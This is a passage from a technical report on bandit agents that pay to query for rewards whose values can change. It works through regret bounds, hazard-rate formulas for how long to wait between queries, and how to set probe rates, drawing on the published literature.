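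Corrections in words contain more information than a single success or failure, but they aren't fully reliable either. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied real conversations with chatbots in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. More than half of the users' messages in later turns contained feedback, little of it positive. Some users wrote that an answer was wrong without explaining how to fix it. Praise could be misleading too, because some users praised a chatbot for going along with an inappropriate request.

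Liu, Zhang and Choi had mixed results when they used this feedback to improve a model, but others think they underrated its value. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked models to revise their answers with and without the user's feedback. In real conversations, a large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without it. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. These figures are approximate because another model judged whether each problem was fixed, and on the real conversations it agreed only weakly with a human annotator.

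The feedback was clearly useful, but it did not always lead to a correct answer, and the converse requires that it always does. But missed corrections weaken the converse only slightly. If each correction works with probability $r$, independently of the others, the agent makes $1/r$ mistakes per switch on average. This average is 1.1 if $r$ is 0.89 and 1.9 if $r$ is 0.53, regardless of the length of the run.

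False corrections are a bigger problem. If users wrongly correct 1% of right actions and the agent obeys every correction, it will make about 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds even if preferences never change. The number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so this agent can also have linear regret, although with a much lower slope than the best blind plan.

### What the linear loss depends on

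The proof assumes that the agent gets no other signal of the change. Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, study this condition more generally. They represent actions as points in a graph and draw an arrow from each action to every action whose loss it reveals, which may include itself. If any action has no arrow pointing to it, the worst-case regret is linear for every strategy, even compared with the best fixed action. In one of their examples, a merchant can taste an apple and discard it, or ship it untasted. Tasting reveals whether the apple is rotten, so the merchant can learn, but a merchant who stops tasting for good can't notice when the harvest goes bad.

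Research on partial monitoring studies agents that see only part of the results of their actions. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) calls a problem "hopeless" if, whatever the agent does, it can't distinguish between actions that might be best. Worst-case regret then grows linearly with the number of rounds, $n$. Krueger and colleagues point out that their problem is only "hard", with worst-case regret proportional to $n^{2/3}$ when rewards are fixed, because the agent can always query to find out more. If rewards can change, the problem becomes hopeless for an agent that has stopped querying for good.

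A free signal can remove the linear loss. Suppose that after A's fall each round has a 1% chance of a complaint, and that complaints have no other cause. The agent then waits 100 rounds on average before it switches to B, and loses 20 however long the run is. If complaints also arrive about once every 1,000 rounds for unrelated reasons, and the agent responds to each complaint with a 20-query check, false alarms add about 200 to its loss over the run. The loss is then linear again, but far below 1,600.

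Many reward changes don't affect which action is best. If A falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and is still the best action, the agent loses nothing by staying with it. Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, point out that the total movement of rewards can grow in proportion to the length of the run while the best action stays the same. This could happen if an assessor scores every action generously on some days and harshly on others. Suk and Kpotufe designed an algorithm that ignores such changes, and so did Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022), in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*. If the best action changes $S$ times, both algorithms have regret of at most order $\sqrt{KT(S+1)}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and neither requires $S$ as an input.

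Both algorithms observe the reward of every action they take, so they can find out whether a change matters. An agent that has stopped querying can't distinguish a fall in A to 0.6 from a fall to 0.3. If B rises from 0.5 to 0.9 instead, staying with A loses 0.2 per round, just as it does after A falls to 0.3. A designer who estimates how often rewards change should therefore count only changes that make another action better than the current one, whether the current action's reward falls or the other's rises.

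The change also has to last. If A recovers 50 rounds after its fall, the agent loses only 10, however long the run is. Suk and Kpotufe ignore changes that reverse quickly enough. In their definition, an action becomes unsafe once its total shortfall over some stretch of $n$ rounds reaches $\sqrt{Kn}$. With two actions and a shortfall of 0.2 per round, this takes 50 rounds. Even an agent with free feedback needs some time to distinguish a real fall from bad luck, so it can't do much about a shorter change. For an agent that pays for feedback, the change has to last longer still, because a 20-query check costs 20, as much as the agent loses in 100 rounds with A after its fall.

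Short changes can still add up to a linear loss if they keep happening. If A falls to 0.3 for 50 rounds out of every 500, an agent that stays with it loses 200 over the run. But it loses only 10 in each episode, less than the 20 it would lose by detecting one. The agent therefore does better than one that checks for every episode, even though its regret is linear.

The algorithm in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) takes this into account by giving low priority to information that will soon be out of date. In the paper's simulations, it outperformed Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, in every changing environment tested. A variant of the coin-flip example from Liu and colleagues' work on defining nonstationary bandits shows why it matters how long information stays current. The first action still averages 0.8, but the second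 action's average is now redrawn at random only with probability $q$ in each round. If the agent finds that the second action's average is 1, it can gain 0.2 per round until the average drops to 0. With $q = 0.001$, the drop takes about 2,000 rounds on average, so the discovery can be worth up to 400. With $q = 0.5$, the discovery is worth at most 0.6 on average, which is less than the cost of one query.

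Finally, the linear result treats a loss in round 9,000 as seriously as one in round 1. Some designers instead multiply the reward in round $t$ by $\beta^t$, where the discount factor $\beta$ is slightly below 1. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, use discounted regret to study agents that settle for a good action because finding the best one would take too long. A shortfall of $D$ in every round then adds up to

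$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t D = \frac{D}{1-\beta}$$

however long the run lasts. With $\beta = 0.999$, a permanent loss of 0.2 per round is worth 200 when it begins. Measured from the start of the run, A's fall after round 2,000 costs only 27, while the first 200 queries cost 181. Such an agent has little reason to worry about late changes.

Discounting makes sense if the run might end at any time. A discount factor of 0.999 then corresponds to a 0.1% chance of ending after each round. Discounting is harder to justify if each round is a different customer, because a wrong answer harms the 9,000th customer as much as the first. In that case the designer should use the undiscounted loss, even though it makes a permanent stop look much worse.

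### When stopping costs less than asking again

Even without discounting, linear regret doesn't prove that an agent should have kept querying. If the agent in the running example queried in every round after the first 200, it would make 9,800 more queries to avoid a loss of at most 1,600. This would be worthwhile only if each query cost less than about 0.16. Occasional checks have a much lower total query cost, but it can still exceed the loss they prevent.

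For a single check, suppose the agent has $N$ rounds left and there is a probability $p$ that a change has already made another action better by $\Delta$ per round. A perfectly reliable check that takes $m$ queries is worth making if

$$p\,\Delta\,N > m\,c$$

With $m = 20$, $c = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.2$, this means $pN$ must be greater than 100. If A has certainly fallen, the check is worthwhile when more than 100 rounds remain. If there is a 10% chance that it has fallen, more than 1,000 rounds must remain. Halfway through the run, the check is worthwhile if that chance is above about 2%.

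The 20-query check can be wrong, which raises the break-even point. If the agent switches to B by mistake halfway through the run and never switches back, it loses almost 1,000. Allowing for false alarms and missed changes, the check is worth making halfway through only if the chance that A has fallen is above about 4%.

The same calculation shows when a permanent stop is the cheaper choice:

- **The run is short.** If the run ended after round 2,100, A's fall would cost only 20, which is the price of one check.
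- **The gap is small.** If A fell to 0.48, the agent would lose 0.02 per round, or 160 over the remaining 8,000 rounds. Measuring A's average with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 2,500 queries.
- **Queries are expensive.** Even if A had certainly fallen, a check halfway through the run would be worthwhile only if a query cost less than about 47.

The chance of a change matters just as much. If A is certain to fall at a random point, nine evenly spaced checks cut the average loss from 1,000 to about 100, and making them loses at most 180, so they are well worth making. If the chance of a fall is only 10%, the checks save about 90 on average, but making them still loses nearly 180. The agent would then do better never to query again, even though its regret is linear.

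One check halfway through would still be worthwhile in that case. There is a 5% chance that A has fallen by then, and the check saves about 31 on average and costs 20. The break-even query cost is about 1.6, so the agent should check if a query costs 1 but not if it costs 2.

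## Building expected change into the agent's query rule

The break-even calculation for a single check takes as given the chance that the rewards have already changed. An agent that expects change can work out this chance from the time since its last query and use it to decide when to ask again.

Take a version of the running example without noise. Action A gives exactly 0.7 in its high state and exactly 0.3 in its low state, while B always gives 0.5. After each round, A switches state with probability $h$, the hazard rate. A query of A has just found it high. Let $b_k$ be the probability that A is low $k$ rounds later, if the agent hasn't queried since. A is low in the next round if it was low and stayed low, or was high and flipped, so

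$$b_{k+1} = (1-h)\,b_k + h\,(1-b_k), \qquad b_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1-(1-2h)^k\right]$$

With $h$ = 1/10,000, the belief that A is low reaches 1% after 100 rounds and 9% after 1,000, and it approaches 50% in the long run. The stopping argument covers the case where $h$ is 0 and this belief stays at 0.

Suppose the agent can make just one more query, with $N$ rounds left. If it finds A low, it switches to B and gains $\Delta = 0.2$ per round. A may later flip back, so the expected gain shrinks by a factor of $1-2h$ each round. The query is therefore worth

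$$b_k\,\frac{\Delta}{2h}\left[1-(1-2h)^N\right]$$

In a run of 10,000 rounds with the last query in round 200, this comes to about 8 in round 300 and 121 in round 2,000. It peaks at 195 near the middle of the run and is still 75 in round 9,000. If a query costs 1, querying remains worthwhile until about a dozen rounds before the end.

### The right moment to ask

Even when a query is worth making, the agent may do better to wait. Early in the run, the value of a single query passes 1 after only 12 rounds. An agent that asked whenever this happened would lose roughly as much to queries as it would by never asking again (568 on average over 10,000 rounds), because the benefit of each query would barely exceed $c$. When rewards change, the rule of querying when the value of information exceeds $c$ holds only if the calculation compares asking now with asking later, as well as with never asking.

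Comparing the query cost with the loss expected in the current round leads to the opposite mistake. *Monitoring State Transitions in Markovian Systems with Sampling Cost* (Saurav, Shroff and Liang, 2025) studies this "greedy" rule for a monitor that can either guess a changing state or query it. In one example, the state moves once, to one of two equally likely positions, and stays there. A wrong guess and a query each cost 1. Guessing has an expected loss of 0.5 per round, so the greedy monitor never queries and incurs that expected loss every round. The best policy queries once and then always guesses correctly. In the running example, the expected loss in a round never exceeds 0.1, so a greedy agent with a query cost of 1 would never query either.

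The right threshold lies between these two. Let $g$ be the average cost per round of the best schedule, counting both queries and lost reward. Waiting one more round loses $b_k\Delta$ on average. As long as this is less than $g$, waiting brings the average cost down, and once it is more, waiting pushes the average up. The agent should therefore query when

$$b_k \ge \frac{g}{\Delta}$$

Between queries the agent learns nothing new about A, so its belief depends only on the last answer and the time since then. The threshold is therefore equivalent to a fixed wait. Saurav and colleagues prove this for any number of states, provided the monitor knows how likely each transition is. The best wait after a query depends only on the state it revealed.

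### How long to wait

If changes are rare, a simple formula gives the wait. Suppose the agent queries every $\tau$ rounds. Queries then cost $c/\tau$ per round. The chance of a change between two queries is about $h\tau$, and on average the change comes halfway through, so the agent loses $\Delta$ in each of the remaining $\tau/2$ rounds. The total cost per round is

$$\frac{c}{\tau} + \frac{h\Delta\tau}{2}$$

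This is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

$$\tau^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{h\Delta}}, \qquad g = \sqrt{2ch\Delta}$$

With $c = 1$, $h$ = 1/10,000 and $\Delta = 0.2$, the agent should query about every 316 rounds, when its belief that A is low has reached about 3%. The loss, including queries, is 0.0063 per round, or 63 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 568 for never asking again. Because the wait between queries grows with the square root of $c$, quadrupling $c$ only doubles the wait.

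This is a simplified calculation made for illustration, not a published result. It makes several assumptions:

- One query reveals the change, with no noise.
- Changes are rare enough that two seldom fall between one query and the next.
- There is only one kind of change, which makes the incumbent worse than another action by a known amount.
- The agent knows $h$, and the run is long compared with the wait.

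Noise increases the number of queries each check needs. If the agent needs the 20-query check from the earlier example, $c$ becomes 20 and the wait grows to about 1,400 rounds. The loss over 10,000 rounds rises to about 283, not counting false alarms.

The best wait is also longer for a challenger. If B is the incumbent and A was low when last checked, checking A reduces net reward by 1.2, including the reward lost by taking A, and the best wait is about 346 rounds.

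### Inspecting things that wear out

Research on maintenance deals with the same trade-off, since a machine can fail without anyone noticing and each inspection costs money. Reisinger and Tam (2022), in *Markov decision processes with observation costs*, solve a small problem of this kind exactly. A machine earns 1 per round while its setting matches its condition, and nothing otherwise. The match survives each round with probability $p$. Once lost, it doesn't return until the operator inspects the machine and resets it. As in active reinforcement learning, the operator collects the rewards without seeing them. If the operator discounts each round by a factor $\gamma$, the best interval $m$ maximises

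$$\frac{p\sum_{k=0}^{m-2}(\gamma p)^k + \gamma^{m-1}(1-c)}{1-\gamma^m}$$

The numerator is the expected return over one interval, including the inspection at its end, and the denominator accounts for all the intervals that follow. With $p = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the operator should inspect every 5 rounds if an inspection costs 1, and every 20 rounds if it costs 5. Above a cost of about 6.9, the operator should never inspect, because a freshly reset machine can't be expected to earn that much before it fails. An agent that fully expects change may therefore still be right to stop asking.

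Inspections in this model always reveal the truth. *When to look at a noisy Markov chain in sequential decision making* (Krishnamurthy, 2012) allows noisy observations. A decision-maker must announce when a system has entered a target state, such as a fault, and is penalized for each observation, each round of delay and a false alarm. After each observation, it chooses how long to wait for the next, for example 1, 3, 5 or 10 rounds. Krishnamurthy proves that under certain conditions the best waits get shorter as the target state becomes more probable. Without those conditions, the best waits may not follow this pattern.

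The interval between queries therefore varies when answers are noisy. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.7 or 0.3, as in the original example, and the agent queries when it thinks there is a 3.2% chance that A is at 0.3. A success lowers this chance to 1.4%, so the agent can wait. A failure raises it to 7.1%, which is a reason to ask again soon. Five failures in a row raise it to about 69%, so the agent should switch to B. This uses far fewer queries than making 20 every time, because most checks end after one or two.

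### Answers that expire

As changes become more frequent, the agent should at first query more often, but each answer also stays useful for less time. An answer that holds for about $1/h$ rounds and gains at most $\Delta$ in each is worth at most about $\Delta/h$. That limit is 2,000 when $h$ = 1/10,000, but only 0.8 when $h$ = 1/4, which is less than the agent loses by querying.

For the flipping reward, the limit is even lower, about $\Delta/(4h)$, because the agent is never more than 50% sure that it has the wrong action, and A may flip back after it switches. The table compares the formula with the best interval for this reward, counting every query as a loss of 1, whichever action the agent was taking.

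| Average time between flips | Interval from the formula | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 rounds | 316 rounds | 323 rounds |
| 1,000 rounds | 100 rounds | 107 rounds |
| 100 rounds | 32 rounds | 41 rounds |
| 20 rounds | 14 rounds | Never ask |

The formula works well for slow changes, but if changes are fast, an agent following it will query often when it shouldn't query at all. A designer should therefore check that the wait the formula gives is much shorter than the average time between changes.

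Liu and colleagues designed predictive sampling to address this problem. It improves on Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each action's current average reward and takes the action with the highest draw. They show how Thompson sampling can fail in a version of the earlier coin-flip example. The first action now averages 0.99, and the second still averages either 0 or 1, but its average is redrawn at random in 99% of rounds. Knowing the second action's current average is therefore almost useless, yet Thompson sampling takes that action at least 49.5% of the time. It earns at most 0.75 per round, while always taking the first action earns 0.99.

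Predictive sampling instead draws a sequence of plausible future rewards, then estimates each action's current reward as if that future were known. If an action's reward changes slowly, its future rewards are strong evidence about its current one, so the estimate varies a lot between draws and the agent sometimes tries the action to learn more. If the reward changes quickly, the estimate stays near the long-run average. For the second action in the example, the estimate always lies between 0.245 and 0.755, so the agent never takes that action.

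The same happens with gradual drift. Suppose an action's average reward keeps a fraction $\gamma$ of its distance from its long-run mean each round, and both this average and the noise have a variance of 1. For an action the agent has never tried, the variance of the estimate under predictive sampling is 56% of its variance under Thompson sampling if $\gamma$ is 0.9, but only 0.5% if $\gamma$ is 0.1. An agent using predictive sampling sees the reward of every action it takes, so it only has to choose which actions to explore. An agent that has to query for rewards must also apply this reasoning when deciding whether to query.

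An answer also loses value if the agent discounts the future. *Learning about Variable Demand in the Long Run* (Rustichini and Wolinsky, 1992) studies a seller who learns about changing demand from sales. It finds that even if demand changes at a negligible rate, a seller who discounts future profit departs from the policy of a fully informed seller with non-negligible probability. The flipping reward suggests why. If the agent's discount factor is below 0.9, a query that costs 1 isn't worth making even when A is as likely to be low as high. The agent therefore never asks, and in the long run it takes the wrong action half the time, however rare the flips are.

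*Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment* (1999) finds that a small difference in the discount rate or the rate of change can abruptly switch a similar seller's best policy between two regimes. In one, the seller experiments heavily and tracks demand well. In the other, the seller experiments moderately, tracks demand poorly and eventually becomes "trapped" in using only some of the available actions.

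### When the assumed rate is wrong

The formula is fairly forgiving of errors in $h$. If the true hazard rate is $\rho$ times the assumed one, the agent's cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\rho} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

times the lowest possible cost. An error by a factor of 4 adds 25%, and an error by a factor of 100 makes the cost about five times as high. For example, an agent that expects one change per million rounds queries every 3,162 rounds. If the true rate is one per 10,000, the formula gives a cost of 319 over 10,000 rounds instead of 63. The exact figure for the flipping reward is about 262, because A sometimes recovers before the next query.

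The multiplier is the same if the agent assumes a rate 100 times too high, but the operator is more likely to notice, because nearly all the extra loss comes from unnecessary queries, which show up on a bill. If the assumed rate is too low, most of the loss is missed reward that nobody observes.

The multiplier doesn't apply when the true rate is so high that several changes happen between queries. If the agent assumes one flip per 10,000 rounds and the true rate is one per 100, A flips about three times between queries. The agent then loses about 877 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 571 at the best interval and about 1,000 if it never asked, so most of the benefit of asking is gone.

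An agent that assigns zero probability to change never queries again once it has stopped. If the true rate of change is 1/10,000, it loses an average of 568 in the first 10,000 rounds and close to 1,000 in each later 10,000. Even if someone makes it query, its estimates adjust slowly. Suppose it has seen A succeed in 70 of 100 queries, B's success rate is 0.5, and A's success rate then falls to 0.3. The agent treats the new failures as bad luck and averages them with the old results, so it needs about 100 more queries before its estimate for A drops to 0.5. If it had seen the same success rate over 1,000 queries, it would need about 1,000 more.

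Krishnamurthy gives a more general bound for the costly-observation problem. The extra loss from using the wrong model is at most proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models' predictions differ. This divergence can be infinite if one model rules out something the other allows. The bound may therefore not protect an agent that rules out change by assuming a hazard rate of zero, and assuming even a very small rate is much safer.

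A designer can avoid stating a hazard rate by having the agent forget old data. Keskin and Zeevi (2015) give older observations less weight when demand changes smoothly. Ghoorchian, Kortukov and Maghsudi (2023), in *Online Learning with Costly Features in Non-stationary Environments*, estimate rewards from only the last $w$ rounds, for an agent that chooses which information to observe about each case before acting. If an agent that asks for rewards did the same, it would have no data left $w$ rounds after its last query, so it couldn't stay confident for ever. But the designer would still have to choose $w$, which means assuming something about how quickly rewards change.

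### Learning the rate from few queries

Liu and colleagues assume that the agent knows how quickly rewards change, and suggest estimating this from past data. An operator may have records that help, such as how often the assessors' guidelines have changed. The agent's own early queries are much less informative. If it queries in each of the first 200 rounds and sees no change, any hazard rate up to about 1.5% is still plausible. The query intervals that match these rates run from 26 rounds to infinity. If the agent instead spread the 200 queries over 10,000 rounds and again saw no change, the upper limit on the hazard rate would fall to about 0.03%.

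Saurav and colleagues also advise against estimating the rates from an initial block of consecutive queries, because small errors grow when the monitor predicts many rounds ahead. Their method adjusts the estimated rates after every query, however long the gap since the last one, by comparing the observed state with the probabilities it had predicted. In their simulations, when queries carried a high penalty, the method did slightly worse than a greedy monitor that knew the true rates, because it made fewer queries and so learned more slowly.

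Even well-spaced queries reveal little about the rate of change if changes are rare. If rewards change once per 10,000 rounds on average, a 10,000-round run has a 37% chance of containing no changes. But a rough estimate of the rate is often enough, since an error by a factor of 4 adds only 25% to the agent's loss. After four observed changes, the estimate is typically off by about half. An operator with many agents could observe four changes quickly by pooling the agents' records, if their rewards change at similar rates.

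The agent can also start with a guess and revise it. Suppose its initial estimate of one change per 10,000 rounds carries as much weight as one change observed over that time. After $t$ rounds in which its queries reveal no change, the estimate is $1/(10{,}000+t)$. The wait between queries grows from 316 rounds to 447 after 10,000 quiet rounds, and to 1,000 after 90,000. Over a million quiet rounds, the agent makes about 570 queries, compared with more than 3,000 at a fixed interval of 316. But a change after 90,000 quiet rounds goes unnoticed for about 500 rounds on average, instead of 158.

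This agent queries less and less often but never stops, because its estimate of the rate never reaches zero. Other ways of estimating the rate don't guarantee this. Saurav and colleagues warn that if a crude early estimate implies that querying is never worthwhile, the monitor collects no more data and can't correct the estimate. They therefore make the monitor query at least once every $N$ rounds regardless of its estimates, and prove that the estimates then converge to the true rates.

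## Setting a minimum rate of queries

A minimum rate of queries, like the one Saurav and colleagues set for their monitor, also helps when an agent assumes that rewards never change or has estimated the hazard rate during an unusually quiet period. With a minimum in place, the designer doesn't have to rely on the agent's beliefs about how often rewards change.

A probe is a query the agent makes to check for change, whether or not it is uncertain. If rewards never change, probes don't help the agent, so the designer wants few of them. But the more rarely the agent probes a challenger, the longer it can take to notice that the challenger has improved.

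### The weakness of settling quickly

When rewards are fixed, the best bandit algorithms have regret that grows only with the logarithm of the run length $T$. They achieve this by taking each inferior action less and less often. Garivier and Moulines prove that any policy with logarithmic regret under fixed rewards has regret at least of order $T/\log T$, which is almost linear, on some problem where rewards change abruptly. When a run grows from 10,000 to 1,000,000 rounds, $T/\log T$ grows by a factor of about 67, compared with 10 for $\sqrt{T}$.

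In the proof, a challenger becomes the best action for a single period and then returns to its old level. The running example, in which A succeeds with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.5, gives a simplified version. Suppose an agent would try B ten times in 10,000 rounds if nothing changed. Divide the run into 20 periods of 500 rounds. At least ten of these periods contain no trial of B. If B's success rate rises to 0.9 during one randomly chosen period, there is at least an even chance that the agent never notices and loses 0.2 in each of the 500 rounds. Its average loss from the change is therefore at least 50. If the agent would try B only five times, the same argument with ten periods of 1,000 rounds gives an average loss of at least 100.

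Fewer trials thus mean less regret if nothing changes and more if something does. Garivier and Moulines express this as

$$R_{\text{change}} \ge C\,\frac{T}{R_{\text{fixed}}}$$

where $R_{\text{fixed}}$ is the policy's regret under fixed rewards, $R_{\text{change}}$ is its average regret when the challenger improves in a random period, and $C$ depends on the reward distributions. It follows that no policy can keep both below order $\sqrt{T}$. In their model the agent sees the reward of every action it takes. For an agent that pays, only the trials it queries can reveal an improvement, so its position is worse.

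Probes help only if the agent doesn't let old data outweigh their results. Garivier and Moulines simulated UCB1, a standard algorithm that takes the action with the highest plausible average reward, on three actions with success rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The third rate rose to 0.9 between rounds 3,000 and 5,000. UCB1 detected the rise quickly because its estimate for the third action was still uncertain. After round 5,000, it took a very long time to return to the first action, even though it observed the reward in every round. After 2,000 trials at 0.9, it takes another 8,000 trials at 0.4 for the average to fall to 0.5.

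### Probing at random

Zhang works out how many probes are enough for a simple family of problems. The incumbent always gives a reward of 1/2, and each of $n$ challengers starts at $1/2 - g$. Either nothing ever changes, or one challenger rises to $1/2 + g$ at some point and stays there. The agent knows all this, but not whether or when a challenger will improve, or which one. Rewards have no noise, so the agent can recognise the improved challenger from a single probe.

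Zhang's algorithm takes a random challenger with probability $p$ in each round and the incumbent otherwise. Once it finds an improved challenger, it takes that one for the rest of the run. If nothing changes, it makes about $pT$ probes and loses $g$ on each, or $gpT$ in total. If a challenger improves, the algorithm needs $n/p$ rounds on average to find it, and loses another $g$ in each of them. Its regret is therefore at most

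$$gpT + g\min\left(T,\ \frac{n}{p}\right)$$

Zhang's agent has no query cost. To illustrate the effect of one, this report adds a cost $c$ per query, which is not part of Zhang's results. The agent never has to query the incumbent, because in this family only a challenger can change. The loss from each probe then rises from $g$ to $c + g$, and the worst-case total becomes $(c+g)pT + gn/p$, provided that $n/p$ is no longer than the run. The table shows the versions with and without a query cost for one challenger, $g = 0.2$ and 10,000 rounds.

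| Probe rate $p$ | Average number of probes | No change, free feedback | Worst case, free feedback | No change, $c = 1$ | Worst case, $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 2 | 202 | 12 | 212 |
| 0.004 | 40 | 8 | 58 | 48 | 98 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 20 | 40 | 120 | 140 |

Just ten probes reduce the worst case by about 90%. With free feedback the best rate is $\sqrt{n/T}$, or 0.01. With a query cost of 1 it is

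$$p^* = \sqrt{\frac{gn}{(c+g)T}} \approx 0.004$$

and the worst-case total is about 98. Half of that is the price of the probes, which the agent pays even if nothing changes. The other half is the reward it loses before it finds the improvement.

Noise raises these figures. If B's success rate can rise from 0.5 to 0.9, the agent could query B 20 times and switch if at least 15 trials succeed. This check detects 99% of improvements and gives a false alarm 2% of the time, but the agent loses 24 per check instead of 1.2. The best rate is then about one check per 1,100 rounds, and the worst-case total loss rises to about 440, not counting errors.

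### Why better timing can't remove the trade-off

Could a cleverer algorithm place its probes so well that it needs hardly any? Zhang proves that it could not. Let $R_0$ be a policy's regret when nothing changes and $R_1$ its worst regret after one improvement. Unless $R_0$ is very large,

$$R_1 \ge \frac{g^2 n (T-1)}{8(R_0 + gn)}$$

The proof resembles the two-worlds argument. Suppose the agent would try a challenger $N$ times if nothing changed. These trials divide the run into $N+1$ gaps. If the challenger improves during a gap, the agent behaves as it would have otherwise until the next trial. The delay before that trial, averaged over all the moments when the change could happen, is shortest when the gaps are equal. Ten trials in 10,000 rounds leave an average delay of at least 454 rounds, so the average loss is at least 91 wherever the agent places them.

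The inequality holds for every policy, including randomized policies and those with unlimited computing power. Zhang also proves that the worst-case regret can't fall below order $g\sqrt{nT}$, no matter how many probes the agent makes. An agent that probes very often pays for every probe it makes before a late change. Random probing comes within a constant factor of the best possible trade-off between $R_0$ and $R_1$.

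Knowing how much rewards can change would help an agent. Zhang compares policies that lack this information with the best regret rate for agents that have it. For each uninformed policy, there is a problem on which its regret exceeds that rate by a factor that grows at least as fast as $(T/K)^{1/4}$, where $T$ is the length of the run and $K$ is the number of actions. With $K$ fixed, making the run 16 times as long doubles $(T/K)^{1/4}$.

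Evenly spaced probes usually reach a challenger sooner than random ones. At a rate of 0.004, random probing takes 250 rounds on average, and about 750 or more in 5% of cases. A probe every 250 rounds takes 125 on average and never more than 250. But a fixed schedule can miss a pattern that repeats in step with it. If a challenger is better only for weekend customers and every probe falls on a weekday, the agent never finds out. A compromise is to probe once at a random point in each block of 250 rounds. The wait is then always under 500 rounds and averages at most about 156, regardless of when the change happens.

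The trade-off is the same if the improvement is temporary. Zhang's agent follows the improved challenger until its reward drops, then returns to the old incumbent. It sees the drop at once because it observes rewards without querying. An agent that has to query for rewards would also have to query its new incumbent, or it could stay with that action long after the improvement had ended.

### Choosing which actions to probe

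A designer generally needs to plan for both a fall in the incumbent's reward and a rise in a challenger's. Suppose either change would make the challenger better by 0.2, and one noiseless query reveals it. With a query cost of 1, the best rate for probing the incumbent alone is about 0.0045, slightly higher than for the challenger because the agent gives up no reward when it probes the incumbent. If the agent probes both actions at these rates for 10,000 rounds, its total loss is about 94 if nothing changes and about 143 in the worst case after one change.

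The best probe rate and the worst-case total both grow with $\sqrt{n}$, so both are three times as high with nine challengers as with one. Some designs therefore choose carefully which challenger to probe. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) compares probing actions in turn with a rule that takes into account how strongly each action's recent results suggest a change. In runs of 50,000 rounds, with the same number of probes, the rule reduced the average delay for detected changes from 1,624 rounds to 1,030 and raised the number of detected changes from 5.1 to 6.3 out of 9.3. The rule can only use evidence from earlier probes, so each action still needs some probes of its own.

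A designer can skip testing the challengers, the actions the agent doesn't currently prefer, in two situations. One is when rewards can only fall, as with equipment that wears out. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) proves that logarithmic regret is then possible between changes, because a rejected action can't become better than it was. The other is when all rewards change at the same time. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) describes a proposal to drop extra exploration in that case, since any action can reveal the change. Both assume the agent sees the reward of every action it takes, so an agent that has to ask for rewards must still query the action it currently prefers.

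### How far the rate can drop

In Zhang's family, the rewards change at most once, so the best probe rate falls as the run gets longer. With a query cost of 1, it drops from about 0.004 for 10,000 rounds to 0.0004 for 1,000,000, while the number of probes rises from about 41 to 408. The probe rate can approach zero, but the number of probes has to keep growing, because a fixed number leads to linear regret, as in the earlier example with nine checks.

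If changes occur at a constant hazard rate, the probe rate must not approach zero. The best interval between queries then depends on the hazard rate, not on the length of the run, as in the formula for the wait. Suppose an agent probes with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$, and rewards change every 10,000 rounds on average. In round 10,000 its probes are about 100 rounds apart, so it catches most changes early. By round 100 million they are 10,000 rounds apart, and the rewards are more likely than not to change between probes.

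Garivier and Moulines find the same distinction in choosing how much old data to keep. Their sliding-window algorithm uses only the last $\tau$ rounds. If the number of changes grows more slowly than the run length $T$, $\tau$ can grow too, and regret grows sublinearly. If there are $r$ changes per round, the window has to stay bounded, and their regret bound is linear in $T$, of order $T\sqrt{r\log(1/r)}$.

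A designer often doesn't know which of these cases applies. Many algorithms set the total number of probes at order $\sqrt{KMT}$, where $M$ is the number of changes, so they need to know $M$ in advance. *Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024) removes this requirement by lowering the probe rate as the time since the last alarm grows. With two actions and the paper's tuning constant set to 1, the agent starts a session 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on rounds after the alarm, and tries each action once per session. After 10,000 rounds without an alarm, it has held 100 sessions and the next is about 200 rounds away. After a million rounds, it has held 1,000 sessions and the next is about 2,000 rounds away.

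An alarm resets the schedule, so probes become frequent again. If a change triggers an alarm every 10,000 rounds, the agent holds 100 sessions between alarms, so its average probe rate doesn't fall over the run. In simulations with 20,000 rounds and five stable periods, one of the algorithms Li and colleagues combined with this schedule had the lowest regret of all methods tested. It also beat constant-rate methods when there were 100 periods, although the changes came too quickly for the theory to apply. The methods that were given the number of changes probed very often and still missed many of them. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) uses the same schedule for problems in which each action has its own evolving state.

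However, the schedule depends on the alarm, so if the detector misses a change, the probes keep getting rarer. After a million quiet rounds, a detector that needs 20 results from a challenger would take about 40,000 rounds to collect them. A designer who expects changes to continue can set a maximum gap between sessions, which restores a fixed minimum rate.

In *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025) have the agent take every action in turn at set intervals and send these results only to the change detector, not to the algorithm that normally chooses the actions. This lets a designer combine almost any bandit algorithm with almost any detector and still have a guarantee, provided changes are far enough apart. They also prove that with $K$ actions, $T$ steps and $M$ changes, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least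 of order $\sqrt{KMT}$, so quadrupling the number of changes doubles this lower bound.

### Spreading a fixed budget of queries

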